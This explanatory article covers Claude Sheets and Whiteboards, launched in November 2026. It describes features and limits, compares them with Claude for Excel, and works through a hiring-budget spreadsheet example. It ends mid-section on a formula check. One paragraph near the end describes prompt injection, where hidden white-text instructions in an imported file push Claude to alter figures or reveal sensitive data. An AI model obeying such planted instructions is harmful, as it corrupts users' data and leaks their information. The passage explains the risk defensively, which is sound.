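# Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards: how Anthropic's spreadsheet and whiteboard tools work

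## What Anthropic released in November 2026, and what came before it

Claude Sheets is a spreadsheet, and Claude Whiteboards is a shared visual board. People build and edit both together with Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. Both are part of the Claude app, where people chat with the model. Anthropic released them in beta on November 10, 2026, meaning they are still unfinished and may change. Only subscribers to Anthropic's paid plans can use them.

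According to Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026), Claude can often build a spreadsheet with tabs, formulas and drop-down menus from a single typed request, such as one for a hiring budget or a campaign tracker. On a whiteboard, a team can talk through a messy plan out loud, and Claude can lay it out as a timeline with owners and dates.

### The announcements of November 10

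Anthropic presented the tools at an event in San Francisco with several hundred guests. Ami Vora, its chief product officer, told them that software engineers now hand entire tasks to AI, while the work of most other teams has barely changed apart from faster emails and summarised meetings. Forlini (2026) covered the event for Fortune in *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools*, and also reported that Anthropic began presenting itself to stock-market investors the same day and wanted more paying customers outside programming.

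Five things were on the list that day, and they were not equally finished.

| Item | What it is | Status on November 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sheets | A spreadsheet inside Claude | Beta, all paid plans |
| Claude Whiteboards | A shared board inside Claude | Beta, all paid plans |
| Claude Data | Dashboards and reports on company data, until then called Claude Dashboards | Generally available, all paid plans; two of its features in beta |
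| Interactive connectors (upgrade) | Other companies' programs, open inside Claude | Rolling out from that day |
| Claude Meetings | Claude as a participant in video calls | Announced, "coming soon" |

"Generally available" means Anthropic has removed the beta label. In Claude Data, live sharing and certified queries stayed in beta. Certified queries let a company's data team approve one definition of a figure so that two dashboards don't calculate it differently.

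The sources disagree about when Meetings entered beta. Forlini described it on launch day as already in beta for organisations, but Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) listed it as still to come. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the start of the beta to November 12, so Forlini's report was two days early.

### Artifacts, connectors and plans

Readers new to Claude need to know a few of Anthropic's terms, the most important of which is *artifact*. An artifact is a piece of work that Claude keeps separate from the conversation, whereas an ordinary reply scrolls out of sight as the conversation goes on. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* defines it as "anything Claude makes for you that you'd put in front of someone". An artifact opens in a window beside the chat. The user can change it by asking Claude or by editing it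 directly, and can find it later in a tab of the app's sidebar. Claude makes one when the content stands on its own, typically runs past 15 lines, and looks like something the user will want to edit or reuse.

Sheets and Whiteboards are *templates*, which are starting points for artifacts of a particular kind. The other templates are Docs (documents), Slides (presentations), Design (visual layouts and mock-ups), Data and Motion (short animations). There is no separate spreadsheet program to install. A user asks for a sheet in any chat, or picks the template from the message box or the Artifacts tab, and the sheet opens next to the conversation.

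Anthropic rebuilt artifacts in September 2026, so older tutorials can be misleading. It now calls anything made in a chat before September 16 a "legacy artifact". Legacy artifacts still work, but nobody can make new ones, and their controls differ from those in Sheets and Whiteboards.

A *connector* is a link that lets Claude read from another program and act in it. For instance, a user who has switched on the Gmail connector can ask Claude to find or send an email without leaving the chat. Anthropic's connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI to other software. With MCP, a software maker can build one link to its program that works with any AI application that supports the standard.

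An *interactive connector* shows another program's own interface in Claude, whereas an ordinary connector works in the background and Claude reports the result. Anthropic introduced the first interactive connectors in January 2026, with examples such as building a project timeline in Asana or previewing a Slack message before sending it (Anthropic, *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude*, 2026). The November upgrade lets partner companies, including Adobe and Atlassian, embed their whole applications in Claude. Each connector's developer still decides which views and actions to support, according to Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude*.

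Forlini reported that more than 9,000 apps are available as connectors, but Anthropic gave that figure for "connectors and plugins, including community-built ones". A plugin is a package of ready-made instructions and links for a line of work, such as sales, so the number of separate programs that Claude can reach is probably lower.

Claude has a Free plan, three paid plans for individuals (Pro, Max and Ultra) and two for organisations (Team and Enterprise). Docs, Slides and Design come with every plan. Sheets, Whiteboards and Data require a paid plan, and Motion is available only to organisations.

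### From downloadable files to a spreadsheet inside Claude

Claude could make spreadsheets long before Claude Sheets existed. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic let it produce Excel files in a chat, along with documents, slide decks and PDFs. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) explains that Claude generates the file by writing and running code in a private computer environment. The user describes a budget or uploads data, steers the work through the chat, and downloads the result or saves it to Google Drive. The spreadsheets had working formulas and several tabs. The feature began as a preview on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, reached Pro on September 29, and became generally available on paid plans on October 21.

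Once a user downloaded a file, Claude had no access to changes that they or their colleagues made unless someone uploaded it again. Anthropic says the November tools address this problem. It wrote that working with Claude on a project often meant moving the output to another program, where Claude "didn't have live access to follow progress and changes". Brainstorming, it said, typically meant pasting Claude's ideas into another tool before colleagues could join in.

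Anthropic had already been adding Claude to existing spreadsheet programs. Claude for Excel, an add-in for Microsoft's program, went into beta for Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers on November 24, 2025. The release note for that day mentions "additional capabilities", so some users evidently had an earlier version. In February 2026 Anthropic added support for editing pivot tables (Excel's summary tables) and conditional formatting, and in March it let the Excel and PowerPoint add-ins share one conversation. Claude for Excel has since left beta and is also available to Pro subscribers.

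Anthropic followed with an add-on for Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides on October 6, 2026, in beta on all paid plans. The add-on, described in *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026), opens Claude in a sidebar next to a Google file. Claude reads the file and any cells the user has selected, and makes changes in place. By default, it shows each change on a card and waits for approval.

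When Claude Sheets came out, the problem was already smaller than Anthropic made it sound. A subscriber who kept a budget in Excel or Google Sheets and had installed the right add-in could already work with Claude on the current version of the file. The problem was more real for people who used neither add-in, and most real for whiteboards, since Anthropic had no whiteboard of its own before November.

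Anthropic was also building places for finished work inside Claude. On September 16, 2026, Docs, Slides and Design became available in any conversation. By October 8, about three weeks later, people had made more than 45 million documents, decks and designs with them, according to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them anyone went on to use.

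The same announcement brought two more kinds of artifact:

- **Claude Dashboards**, in beta on paid plans, connects to a company's data store, such as Snowflake or BigQuery, or to a customer database such as Salesforce. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and Claude builds charts that stay current as the data changes. Each chart shows the query behind it.
- **Claude Motion**, in beta on Team and Enterprise plans, turns a report or a chart into a short animation. Claude writes code that moves the text and shapes, so the user can still correct a single word or number afterwards.

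Dashboards spent 33 days in beta before Anthropic renamed it Claude Data and declared it generally available. Anthropic removed the beta label from Docs, Slides and Design about three weeks after they became available in every conversation. It has not said when Sheets and Whiteboards will leave beta, but the earlier releases suggest they may not be in beta for long.

With the spreadsheet and whiteboard, a team can in principle take a project from first ideas to a budget to a set of charts without leaving Claude. Anthropic still recommends exporting a sheet to Excel when the work needs Excel's full functionality, and it provides ways to move work from both tools into partners' products. Exporting creates a copy outside Claude, which brings back the old problem unless an add-in or connector covers the program that opens the file.

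### Four products with similar names

Four Anthropic products now have names that are easy to confuse. The quickest way to tell them apart is by where the spreadsheet is.

| Name | Where the spreadsheet is | How a person uses Claude there | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sheets | In Claude | Through the chat beside the sheet, or by typing in the cells | Any paid Claude plan |
| Claude for Excel | In Microsoft Excel | Through a sidebar | A Pro, Max, Team or Enterprise plan |
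| Claude for Google Workspace | In Google Sheets | Through a sidebar, which also works in Google Docs and Slides | Any paid Claude plan |
| Claude for Sheets | In Google Sheets | By typing the formula =CLAUDE() into a cell | A key to Anthropic's developer service, with separate billing |

Claude for Excel is for existing workbooks, particularly financial models. It runs in Excel on the web, Windows, Mac and iPad, and works only on the workbook the user has open. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, its answers cite individual cells, and its changes leave dependent formulas intact. Claude Sheets is a new, much simpler spreadsheet that doesn't require a Microsoft subscription.

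Besides the sidebar add-on, Anthropic offers Google connectors, which are also easy to confuse with Claude Sheets because they look very similar on screen. They can open a Google spreadsheet in a pane beside the Claude chat, where the user and Claude edit it at the same time. But the file is a Google Sheets file that stays in the user's Google account, and Claude can open only what that account's sharing permissions allow.

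Claude for Sheets is older than any of these and does a different job. It adds a function to Google Sheets that sends a prompt to Claude and puts the answer in the cell. Anthropic's *Google Sheets add-on* gives the steps:

1. Get an API key, a code that lets software call the model and charges the use to the holder's developer account.
2. Install the extension from Google's add-on marketplace.
3. Enter the key in the extension's settings, and do so again for every new spreadsheet.
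4. Type a formula such as =CLAUDE("Claude, in one sentence, what's good about the color blue?"). The cell shows "Loading..." and then the reply.

Each cell sends its own prompt, so the function suits repetitive jobs, such as sorting several hundred survey answers into categories or trying one prompt on many examples. Unlike Claude Sheets, it does not plan or build spreadsheets.

The add-on's billing had confused users months before Anthropic released Claude Sheets in November. The marketplace listing, Anthropic's *Claude for Sheets*, explains that the add-on is free and that Anthropic bills each call to the API key, but several reviewers had clearly expected their Claude subscription to cover it. One, Nicolas, complained in February 2026 of paying $20 a month for Claude and then having to pay again to use the plugin. Another, Douglas Lother, warned in January that it works with neither Pro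 nor Max and concluded, "This is not the add on you want." Now that the two products' names differ only by the word "for", more people looking for the new spreadsheet are likely to install the old add-on by mistake.

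## How Claude builds and edits a spreadsheet

Anthropic's two sample requests, a campaign tracker and a hiring budget, use different spreadsheet features. A campaign tracker is mostly a list, with one row for each advertisement, email or event and columns for its owner, date and status. Drop-downs help most here because they limit a cell to a fixed set of entries. Without them, someone could type "done" in one row and "finished" in the next, making the count of completed tasks wrong.

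A hiring budget is mostly arithmetic, so it depends on formulas. A formula is a calculation stored in a cell. The spreadsheet works out the result from other cells and updates it whenever one of them changes. A budget filled with plain numbers would look the same at first, but someone would have to redo the sums every time a salary changed.

### Starting a sheet

People can start a sheet from a chat or from the Sheets template. They can also request artifacts in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. They can't start a sheet on a phone, because Sheets is read-only on mobile.

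The wording of the request may matter, because Claude has other ways to make something that looks like a spreadsheet. It has been able to produce downloadable Excel files since 2025, and it can also build custom artifacts. Anthropic's examples of custom artifacts are an account tracker, a project status board and a contract review table, but it presents a campaign tracker, which sounds similar to an account tracker, as a sheet. Anthropic hasn't explained in its launch announcements how Claude chooses between the two. Picking the Sheets template, or asking for "a Claude Sheet" by name, should ensure that Claude makes a sheet.

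A short request such as "Make a hiring budget" suggests columns and formulas but doesn't include salaries, start dates or an overhead rate. Unless the user has given Claude those figures elsewhere, any numbers in the first version are placeholders that the user has to replace before relying on the total. A longer request can supply the numbers and the rule for combining them.

The launch announcements don't reveal whether Claude builds a sheet by writing and running code, as it does for Excel files.

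### A worked example: three hires

The budget below is an illustration, not output from Claude Sheets. A company plans to hire an engineer at $150,000 a year, a designer at $120,000 and a support analyst at $90,000. In the budget year the engineer will work 10 months, the designer 6 and the analyst all 12. Overhead, meaning costs on top of salary such as payroll taxes and benefits, is 20%. The cost of each hire is:

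salary × months ÷ 12 × (1 + overhead)

A user could put all of this in the request and ask Claude to keep the overhead rate in a cell of its own. One sensible layout would be:

| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overhead | 20% | | |
| 2 | Role | Salary | Months | Cost |
| 3 | Engineer | $150,000 | 10 | `=B3*C3/12*(1+$B$1)` |
| 4 | Designer | $120,000 | 6 | `=B4*C4/12*(1+$B$1)` |
| 5 | Support analyst | $90,000 | 12 | `=B5*C5/12*(1+$B$1)` |
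| 6 | Total | | | `=SUM(D3:D5)` |

The formula in D3 takes ten twelfths of the engineer's $150,000 salary, or $125,000, and adds 20% to get $150,000. The result equals the full salary by coincidence, because ten twelfths times 1.2 is 1.

The dollar signs in `$B$1` keep the reference to the overhead rate fixed when someone copies the formula down the column. References without dollar signs shift down one row with each copy, so B3 becomes B4, which is right for the salary. Without the dollar signs, the formula in row 4 would take the overhead rate from B2, which contains the word "Salary", and return an error. The formula in row 5 would use the engineer's salary as the overhead rate and put the cost of the support analyst at about $13.5 billion.

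Now suppose the finance department raises overhead to 25%. The user changes B1, and the spreadsheet recalculates four other cells.

| Cell | Contents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Overhead (typed in) | 20% | 25% |
| D3 | Engineer | $150,000 | $156,250 |
| D4 | Designer | $72,000 | $75,000 |
| D5 | Support analyst | $108,000 | $112,500 |
| D6 | Total | $330,000 | $343,750 |

The salaries and months stay the same. The total rises by $13,750, which is 5% of the $275,000 the company will pay in salaries that year.

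A worse version of the sheet could show the same $330,000 at the start. If each formula ended in `*1.2` instead of `*(1+$B$1)`, the costs would be correct at 20%, but changing B1 wouldn't affect them. Somebody would have to edit all three formulas to change the rate. If they changed it to 25% but missed the formula in D5, the total would be $339,250, which looks plausible but is $4,500 too low. A user can check which version Claude has built by setting B1 to zero. If the formulas use B1, the total should drop to $275,000.

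### How Claude edits the cells

Once the sheet exists, users can edit cells themselves or ask Claude to do it. Anthropic says Claude edits the cells directly and outlines each new edit so people can track its changes. *Claude Takes on Google Workspace With Sheets and Whiteboards* (Quintet, 2026) also reports that Claude's changes are highlighted as they appear.

For a single number, such as the overhead rate, typing is probably quicker than asking. Claude is more useful when one decision requires several edits. Suppose the company adds a fourth hire, a recruiter at $100,000 who will work for 3 months, with overhead still at 25%. The sheet then needs:

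1. A new row 6 for the recruiter, which pushes the total down to row 7.
2. A copy of the cost formula in D6, which gives $31,250.
3. A total that covers the new row, `=SUM(D3:D6)`, which gives $375,000.

The last step is easy to forget. Without it, the recruiter would be in the list but the total would stay at $343,750. Outlines around the new row and the total would show the user which cells to check.

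But an outline around a cell doesn't necessarily show everything that changed. When Claude edits B1, formulas recalculate the figures in several other cells. Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement whether those cells also get outlines, how long an outline stays, or whether the user can see what the cell contained before. If only B1 is outlined, a colleague checking the total could miss why it changed.

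A changed formula can be harder to notice than a changed number. If the company decided that overhead shouldn't apply to the support analyst, Claude could shorten the formula in D5 to `=B5*C5/12`. The cell would then show $90,000, which looks normal for someone with a $90,000 salary. A colleague would have to select the cell and read the formula to learn that the analyst's cost is calculated differently from everyone else's.

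The outlines suggest that people review Claude's changes after it has made them. In Anthropic's add-on for Google Sheets, by contrast, Claude waits for approval first by default. Anthropic doesn't mention an approval step, a way to reject an edit, or an undo command in its announcement of Claude Sheets. Claude Sheets may well have undo, as most spreadsheet programs do, but it might not be able to reverse a large set of Claude's edits at once. A cautious user would export a copy before asking for a big change.

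It is also unclear how a user points out a group of cells to Claude. Anthropic has built ways to do this in neighbouring products:

- **Written drafts:** since June 2026, users have been able to highlight part of a report or plan and type the change they want, and Claude edits that part, according to the Anthropic release notes.
- **Whiteboards:** a user drags a box around part of the board and asks about it.
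- **Google Sheets:** Claude reads the cells that the user has selected.

Anthropic doesn't claim any of these for Claude Sheets. A user could instead name the cells in the chat, for instance "In D3 to D5, round each cost to the nearest thousand." This should work, since formulas use the same cell addresses. It is also more precise than "round the costs", which could lead Claude to round the total separately, and the result might not match the sum of the rounded costs.

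Anthropic's help documentation also covers Sheets, and Quintet cites it on mobile access. The documentation is the first place to check for an undo command or a selection tool, especially since Sheets is in beta and its controls may change.

### Working in the same sheet as other people

A user can share a sheet with colleagues, who can work on it alongside Claude. Anthropic says teams can organise data, create and edit formulas, and work across several tabs. In the hiring example, a manager might keep the roles on one tab while someone in finance keeps the assumptions on another. Colleagues can also leave comments, according to Quintet, so they can question a salary without overwriting it.

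Anthropic says that teams can collaborate on a whiteboard "in real time", but it says only that people and Claude can work on sheets together. Quintet describes edits being highlighted as they appear, which suggests that sheets update live too. Dynamic Business' *Claude Sheets, Whiteboards and Data for collaboration* says that teammates and Claude can collaborate "in the same cells".

None of them explains what happens if two edits conflict. Suppose a manager asks Claude to raise overhead to 30% just as a colleague in finance types 22% into the same cell. With the recruiter included, the total would be $390,000 at the manager's rate and $366,000 at the colleague's. The software might keep the later edit or warn one of the two people. If it silently kept the later edit, the manager could go into a meeting with a total that is off by $24,000.

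Edits to different cells can also cause trouble. Suppose Claude reports in the chat that the four hires will cost $375,000, and a colleague then changes the designer's 6 months to 8. The total in the sheet becomes $400,000, but the chat still shows the old figure. Anthropic launched these tools partly to give Claude live access to such changes, so Claude should be able to give the new total if someone asks again. It is less clear whether Claude notices a colleague's edit without being asked. The total in the sheet is therefore more reliable than a figure in the chat, which may have been correct only when Claude wrote it.

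A colleague's edit is more likely to interfere with a long task than with a quick one, such as changing a single rate. If Claude is reorganising several tabs, a colleague could add a row halfway through, and Anthropic hasn't said whether Claude would include that row, skip it or start again. Until someone tests this, teams would be wise to agree on who is asking Claude for large changes and to avoid editing the affected cells until it has finished.

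### Functions, charts and imported files

A function is a ready-made calculation for use in formulas, such as SUM, which adds up a range of cells. Quintet reports that Sheets supports 144 functions, and Dynamic Business says "about 144". Excel has several hundred more.

The 144 functions are plenty for a budget like the one above. The example needs only SUM, because multiplication and division are operators, not functions. A fuller version might add a column E with a drop-down for each hire's status and use `=SUMIF(E3:E5,"Approved",D3:D5)` to total the cost of approved hires only. With the engineer and designer approved and overhead at 20%, that formula gives $222,000. SUMIF is one of the most common spreadsheet functions, so Sheets probably supports it, though neither outlet lists the 144 by name.

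Anthropic mentions fewer features in its announcement than the two outlets do.

| Feature | Anthropic's announcement | Quintet | Dynamic Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabs, formulas and drop-downs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formatting | Yes | Not mentioned | Conditional formatting |
| Charts | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Comments | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Number of functions | Not mentioned | 144 | About 144 |
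| Maximum size | Not mentioned | 100,000 cells | Not mentioned |
| Files people can import | Not mentioned | Excel, Google Sheets | CSV, Excel, Google Sheets |

A number as exact as 144 very likely came from Anthropic, so the two outlets' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts of the functions would be. Dynamic Business names no source for its list, and Quintet cites Anthropic's help documentation only for mobile access. The claims about charts and about importing Excel and Google Sheets files are probably reliable because they also likely came from Anthropic. Only Dynamic Business reports conditional formatting and CSV import.

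Conditional formatting changes how a cell looks when its contents meet a rule. In the three-person budget, a user could make the total turn red when it exceeds $340,000. The total would look normal at 20% overhead and turn red at 25%, so a manager would see the problem without reading the figures. A chart of column D would show at a glance that the engineer is the most expensive hire and the designer the cheapest.

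The size limit affects imports more than new sheets. The three-person budget fills about 20 cells, and a campaign tracker with 12 columns and 500 rows has 6,000. But a 20-column export from a sales system reaches 100,000 cells at 5,000 rows, and many companies would exceed that within a year. Neither outlet says whether Sheets rejects a file that is too large or imports only part of it.

It is better to import a budget as an Excel file than as a CSV file, because an Excel file can hold formulas, formatting and several tabs. CSV is a plain-text format that holds a single table and normally only the displayed values. If the company imported its hiring budget into Claude Sheets as a CSV file, the total would arrive as the number 330,000 without its formula, so changing the overhead rate would not update it. The user could ask Claude to rebuild the formulas, but would then have to check them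 as carefully as in a new sheet.

Even an Excel import may be incomplete. A workbook might use a function outside the 144 that Sheets supports, and Sheets could then show an error or keep the last calculated value. An error is easy to see, but a value that no longer updates looks correct until someone changes an input, so it is worth changing one or two inputs after any import to check that the results update.

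### Which model does the work

Anthropic doesn't name the model behind Sheets in its announcement, though in February 2026 it told users that Claude for Excel had moved to Opus 4.6. In the seven weeks before Sheets came out, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the cheaper and faster Sonnet 5.5, and Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the three, according to its release notes. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, the day before the launch, according to Quintet.

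The Claude app has a menu for choosing a model, and the simplest guess is that the model a person picks for the chat also edits the spreadsheet. If so, colleagues sharing a budget spreadsheet could get different results from the same request if they had chosen different models. The choice could also affect how much a person can do before reaching their plan's usage limits, since Sheets counts toward them.

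The choice of model matters less for the arithmetic, because Claude writes a formula such as `=B3*C3/12*(1+$B$1)` and the spreadsheet calculates the result. A weaker model is therefore unlikely to get 150,000 × 10 ÷ 12 wrong in the sheet. It is more likely to choose the wrong formula, for example by applying the overhead rate twice or leaving the recruiter out of the total.

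## What Claude Sheets cannot do, and how far to trust its results

Claude Sheets suits work about as simple as the hiring budget, which needs little more than multiplication and a sum. Anthropic wrote at launch that sheets have "simple spreadsheet functionality" for now and that it is working on adding more. It directs anyone who needs all of Excel's features to export the sheet or use Claude for Excel. Jeroen Vonk, who writes for the Dutch site SparkOne, answered "Not yet" to the question of whether Sheets can replace Excel (Vonk (2026), in *Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data*).

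### The missing features

In launch week, Quintet and Dynamic Business each published a list of features missing from Claude Sheets. Both lists include pivot tables, protected ranges, live data connections and editing on a phone. Only Quintet lists sorting by several columns, and only Dynamic Business lists macros and filter views.

| Missing feature | What it does in other spreadsheets | A task it rules out in Sheets |
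|---|---|---|
| Pivot tables | Group rows and total them by category | Turning a 500-row campaign tracker into a table of spending by channel and month with a few clicks |
| Macros | Replay a stored series of steps | Tidying up a weekly report at the press of a button |
| Protected ranges | Let only certain people edit certain cells | Locking the overhead rate so that only finance can change it |
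| Filter views | Let one person hide rows without hiding them from others | Looking at only your own campaigns while colleagues see all of them |
| Multi-column sorting | Sort by one column, then by another within it | Listing campaigns by owner, with each owner's campaigns in date order |
| Live data connections | Bring in figures from another program as they change | Showing today's advertising spend without anyone pasting it in |
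| Editing on a phone | Lets people change cells away from a computer | Correcting a salary on the way to a meeting |

Ordinary formulas can replace a small pivot table. For 6 channels and 12 months, the summary needs 72 cells, each adding up the rows that match one channel and one month. Claude could write all 72 after a single request, but the result is less flexible than a pivot table. To see spending by owner instead of by channel, an Excel user can drag a different column into the pivot table, while a Claude Sheets user would need a new set of formulas. And if a colleague adds a seventh channel to the tracker, the summary will leave out that channel's spending until someone adds a row for it.

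Claude Sheets has no macros, but a user can partly make up for this by typing the same request for a report every Friday. Unlike a macro, which repeats exactly the same steps, Claude interprets the request again each time and may format the report differently. Each request also counts toward the plan's usage limits.

Protected ranges are harder to replace. Colleagues who can edit a sheet can presumably edit any cell in it, and so can Claude when one of them asks. A comment beside the overhead rate can ask people not to change it, but some may not read it.

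Anthropic has a separate product, Claude Data, for live figures. Claude may also be able to look up a figure through a connector and enter it in a sheet, but the figure wouldn't update afterward. A tracker that Claude filled in on Monday would still show Monday's spending on Thursday.

None of these gaps appears to have closed in the first few days. Dynamic Business published its list on November 13, and Anthropic's release notes up to November 12 show no change to Sheets. The notes are weak evidence, though, because they don't mention the launch of Sheets either. The help page for Sheets is a better place to check for new features.

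Claude for Excel gained features within about ten weeks of its beta release, but Excel already had those features, so Anthropic only had to enable Claude to use them. For Sheets, Anthropic has to build the features itself.

### Exporting a sheet

Sheets exports to .xlsx, Excel's format, and to CSV. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list what each export keeps, but the formats set most of the limits. Runable, which makes another AI spreadsheet tool, says in its documentation that its .xlsx files keep formulas, charts and conditional formatting, while its CSV files contain only values.

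| Part of the sheet | Can .xlsx hold it? | Can CSV hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed and calculated values | Yes | Yes |
| Formulas | Yes | Normally only their results |
| Charts | Yes | No |
| Drop-downs and conditional formatting | Yes | No |
| Several tabs | Yes | No, one table per file |

Claude Sheets may not correctly export everything a file format can hold. A user can test the hiring budget by opening the .xlsx file in Excel and changing overhead from 20% to 25%. If the export preserved the formulas, the total will rise from $330,000 to $343,750.

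CSV is still better for loading a list into a database or another program that needs plain data, while .xlsx is better for a budget that someone will keep editing. Vonk expects the sheet's history, comments and shared links to stay in Claude with either format.

### Moving a sheet to a partner's product

Anthropic says users can continue working on a sheet in four partner products:

- **Airtable** is a database that looks like a spreadsheet and can link records in different tables.
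- **Asana** organises tasks by owner and deadline.
- **monday.com** tracks projects on boards, with one row for each task or item.
- **Smartsheet** is a project planner with a spreadsheet-like grid and timelines.

All four suit a campaign tracker, where each row is a piece of work with an owner, a date and a status. In Asana, for instance, a row could become a task assigned to its owner.

A hiring budget fits Airtable less well because its formulas might not transfer. Airtable formulas apply to a whole column and refer to other columns by name, so `=B3*C3/12*(1+$B$1)` would need rewriting. Airtable also has no equivalent of B1, a single cell outside the list that holds the overhead rate. The user could add a column with the rate in every row or type 1.2 into the formula. Typing it in would be less of a problem than in a spreadsheet, since one edit to the formula would update every row.

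Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement how a sheet gets into these products, or whether later changes there show up in Claude. Some users may not have to leave the Claude app, though, since Asana has had an interactive connector since January 2026 and Vonk lists monday.com among the first apps in the November upgrade. What a user can do within Claude depends on the connector.

### Claude Sheets compared with Claude for Excel

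Claude for Excel is the better choice for a complicated workbook, mainly because Excel itself does much more. The table draws on launch coverage for Sheets and Anthropic's current documentation for the add-in. The entries on undo and marking changes come from an older Anthropic help page.

| Feature | Claude Sheets | Claude for Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Beta | Generally available |
| Functions | 144 | All of Excel's, several hundred |
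| Drop-downs, charts and conditional formatting | Yes | Yes |
| Pivot tables | No | Yes, and Claude can edit them |
| Sorting | Not by several columns | Yes, and Claude can sort and filter |
| Macros | No | Excel has them, but Claude can't work with them |
| Outside data | No live connections | Claude can fetch data through connectors |
| Answers that link to cells | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Warning before overwriting data | Not mentioned | Yes |
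| Undo | Not mentioned | Excel's own undo command |
| How Claude marks its changes | Outlines | Highlights, comments and an optional log |
| Phones and tablets | Read-only on mobile | No add-in for iPad or Android |

Links to cells help people check Claude's results. If a user asks how Claude arrived at the revenue figure in C42, the answer includes links to the figure's inputs. In a workbook with a dozen tabs, following those links is much faster than searching by hand.

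The optional log is useful when several people share a workbook. If a user turns it on, Claude adds a tab called "Claude Log" and, after each request, records there what it did. It is unclear how long the outlines in Claude Sheets last, but a colleague who opens the file a week later could still read the log to see what Claude changed.

Claude for Excel has gaps too. Besides macros, Claude can't work with data tables, an Excel feature that recalculates a model for a whole range of inputs. A data table could show the cost of the three hires at several overhead rates:

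| Overhead | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 15% | $316,250 |
| 20% | $330,000 |
| 25% | $343,750 |
| 30% | $357,500 |

Claude could produce the same figures with ordinary formulas in either product, since each total is $275,000 in salaries multiplied by one plus the rate. Using ordinary formulas this way becomes impractical for a large financial model, where one input can affect hundreds of cells.

According to the current documentation, the add-in does not support the iPad because Excel for iPad lacks a component it needs, though the older help page lists the iPad as supported. The current documentation also says that some Windows users lost their add-in chat history and uploaded skills (saved instructions for particular tasks) after Microsoft's September and October updates. Anthropic is working with Microsoft on a fix.

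Sheets is more convenient than Claude in Excel for a small table that a team is building from scratch. Nobody has to install an add-in, and the sheet sits beside the chat where the team planned it. If the table outgrows Sheets, the team can export it to .xlsx and continue with Claude in Excel.

### What tests show about accuracy

Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for Sheets in its launch announcement. Quintet, Vonk and Dynamic Business describe the product's features, but none reports testing whether its formulas were right. Vonk took his facts from Anthropic's pages.

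SpreadsheetBench, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used test of AI on spreadsheet tasks in general. It contains 912 questions from online Excel forums, where people had asked for help with real spreadsheets. The AI receives a spreadsheet and a request, and a program compares the cells it produces with the correct answer. Each question has about three versions of its spreadsheet with different numbers, so a solution that works only for the original numbers fails.

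People scored about 71% on the test. OpenAI reported 45.5% for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and Microsoft reported 57.2% for Agent Mode in Excel that September. Both AI scores are more than a year old and predate the Claude 5.5 models, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do with spreadsheets now.

Even a current score wouldn't directly measure Claude Sheets, because a benchmark tests a model together with its tools. OpenAI's agent, for example, did better when it could edit the spreadsheet file directly. A Claude model that scored well by writing code for a full version of Excel might do worse with the 144 functions in Claude Sheets.

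The tasks also differ. A forum question usually has one correct answer, but "Make a hiring budget" leaves Claude to decide what to include. It could write every formula correctly and still forget overhead. SpreadsheetBench checks the values in the cells, so it wouldn't show whether a colleague could understand the formulas and safely change them later.

Anthropic advises users of Claude for Excel to review all changes before finalising their work. It doesn't recommend the add-in for final client documents without human review, or for audit-critical calculations without verification. Claude Sheets is newer and still in beta, so it deserves at least as much caution.

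Files from other people need extra care because someone can hide instructions to Claude in a cell, a formula or a comment, an attack known as *prompt injection*. For example, a supplier's price list could contain an instruction to change the figures in a budget, written in white text on a white background. Anthropic found in testing that such instructions could make Claude for Excel reveal sensitive information or alter important data. The add-in therefore asks for confirmation before risky operations, and Anthropic tells people to use it only with spreadsheets they trust. Sheets can import Excel files, so the same attack might work there. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar confirmation step in its description of Sheets.

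### An error that is hard to see

Many spreadsheet errors are obvious. A formula that divides by zero shows an error message, and people will notice a cost of $13.5 billion for one support analyst. The typed-in overhead rate is more dangerous because the total is right at first.

Suppose Claude built the faulty version of the hiring budget, with `*1.2` in each cost formula. The manager checks the total, finds that $330,000 is correct and shares the sheet. A month later, finance raises overhead to 25%.

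| | Formulas use B1 | Formulas contain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in D3 | `=B3*C3/12*(1+$B$1)` | `=B3*C3/12*1.2` |
| Total at 20% | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| Total after B1 changes to 25% | $343,750 | $330,000 |

The second sheet now shows an overhead rate of 25%, but the total below it is still calculated at 20%. This makes the budget $13,750 too low, with no visible sign of the error.

The outlines around Claude's edits don't reveal the mistake. When Claude first builds the sheet, every cell is new, so outlines don't help a reviewer tell a good formula from a bad one. If a colleague later asks Claude to change B1 and it edits only that cell, B1 gets an outline in both versions, but the cost formulas in the second version don't, because Claude hasn't changed them. A reviewer who checks only the outlined cells would see that 25% is correct and miss the mistake in the formulas.

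Outlines could help in one case, where Claude notices the problem when asked to raise the rate and changes `*1.2` to `*1.25` in all three formulas. The total would then be right, and the edited formulas would have outlines. A reviewer could ask why changing one rate took three edits, and discover that the rate was typed into the formulas. If nobody noticed this, the same error would return the next time someone changed B1 by hand.

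Setting B1 to zero, as in the earlier test, would expose the error. Another method, which Anthropic suggests for Claude for Excel, is to ask Claude to find typed-in values that should be formulas. This is worth trying in Sheets, but Claude could overlook its own mistake.

For a budget that people will use for months, a permanent check is safer. The user can type this formula into an empty cell:

`=D6-(B3*C3+B4*C4+B5*C5)/12*(1+B1)`

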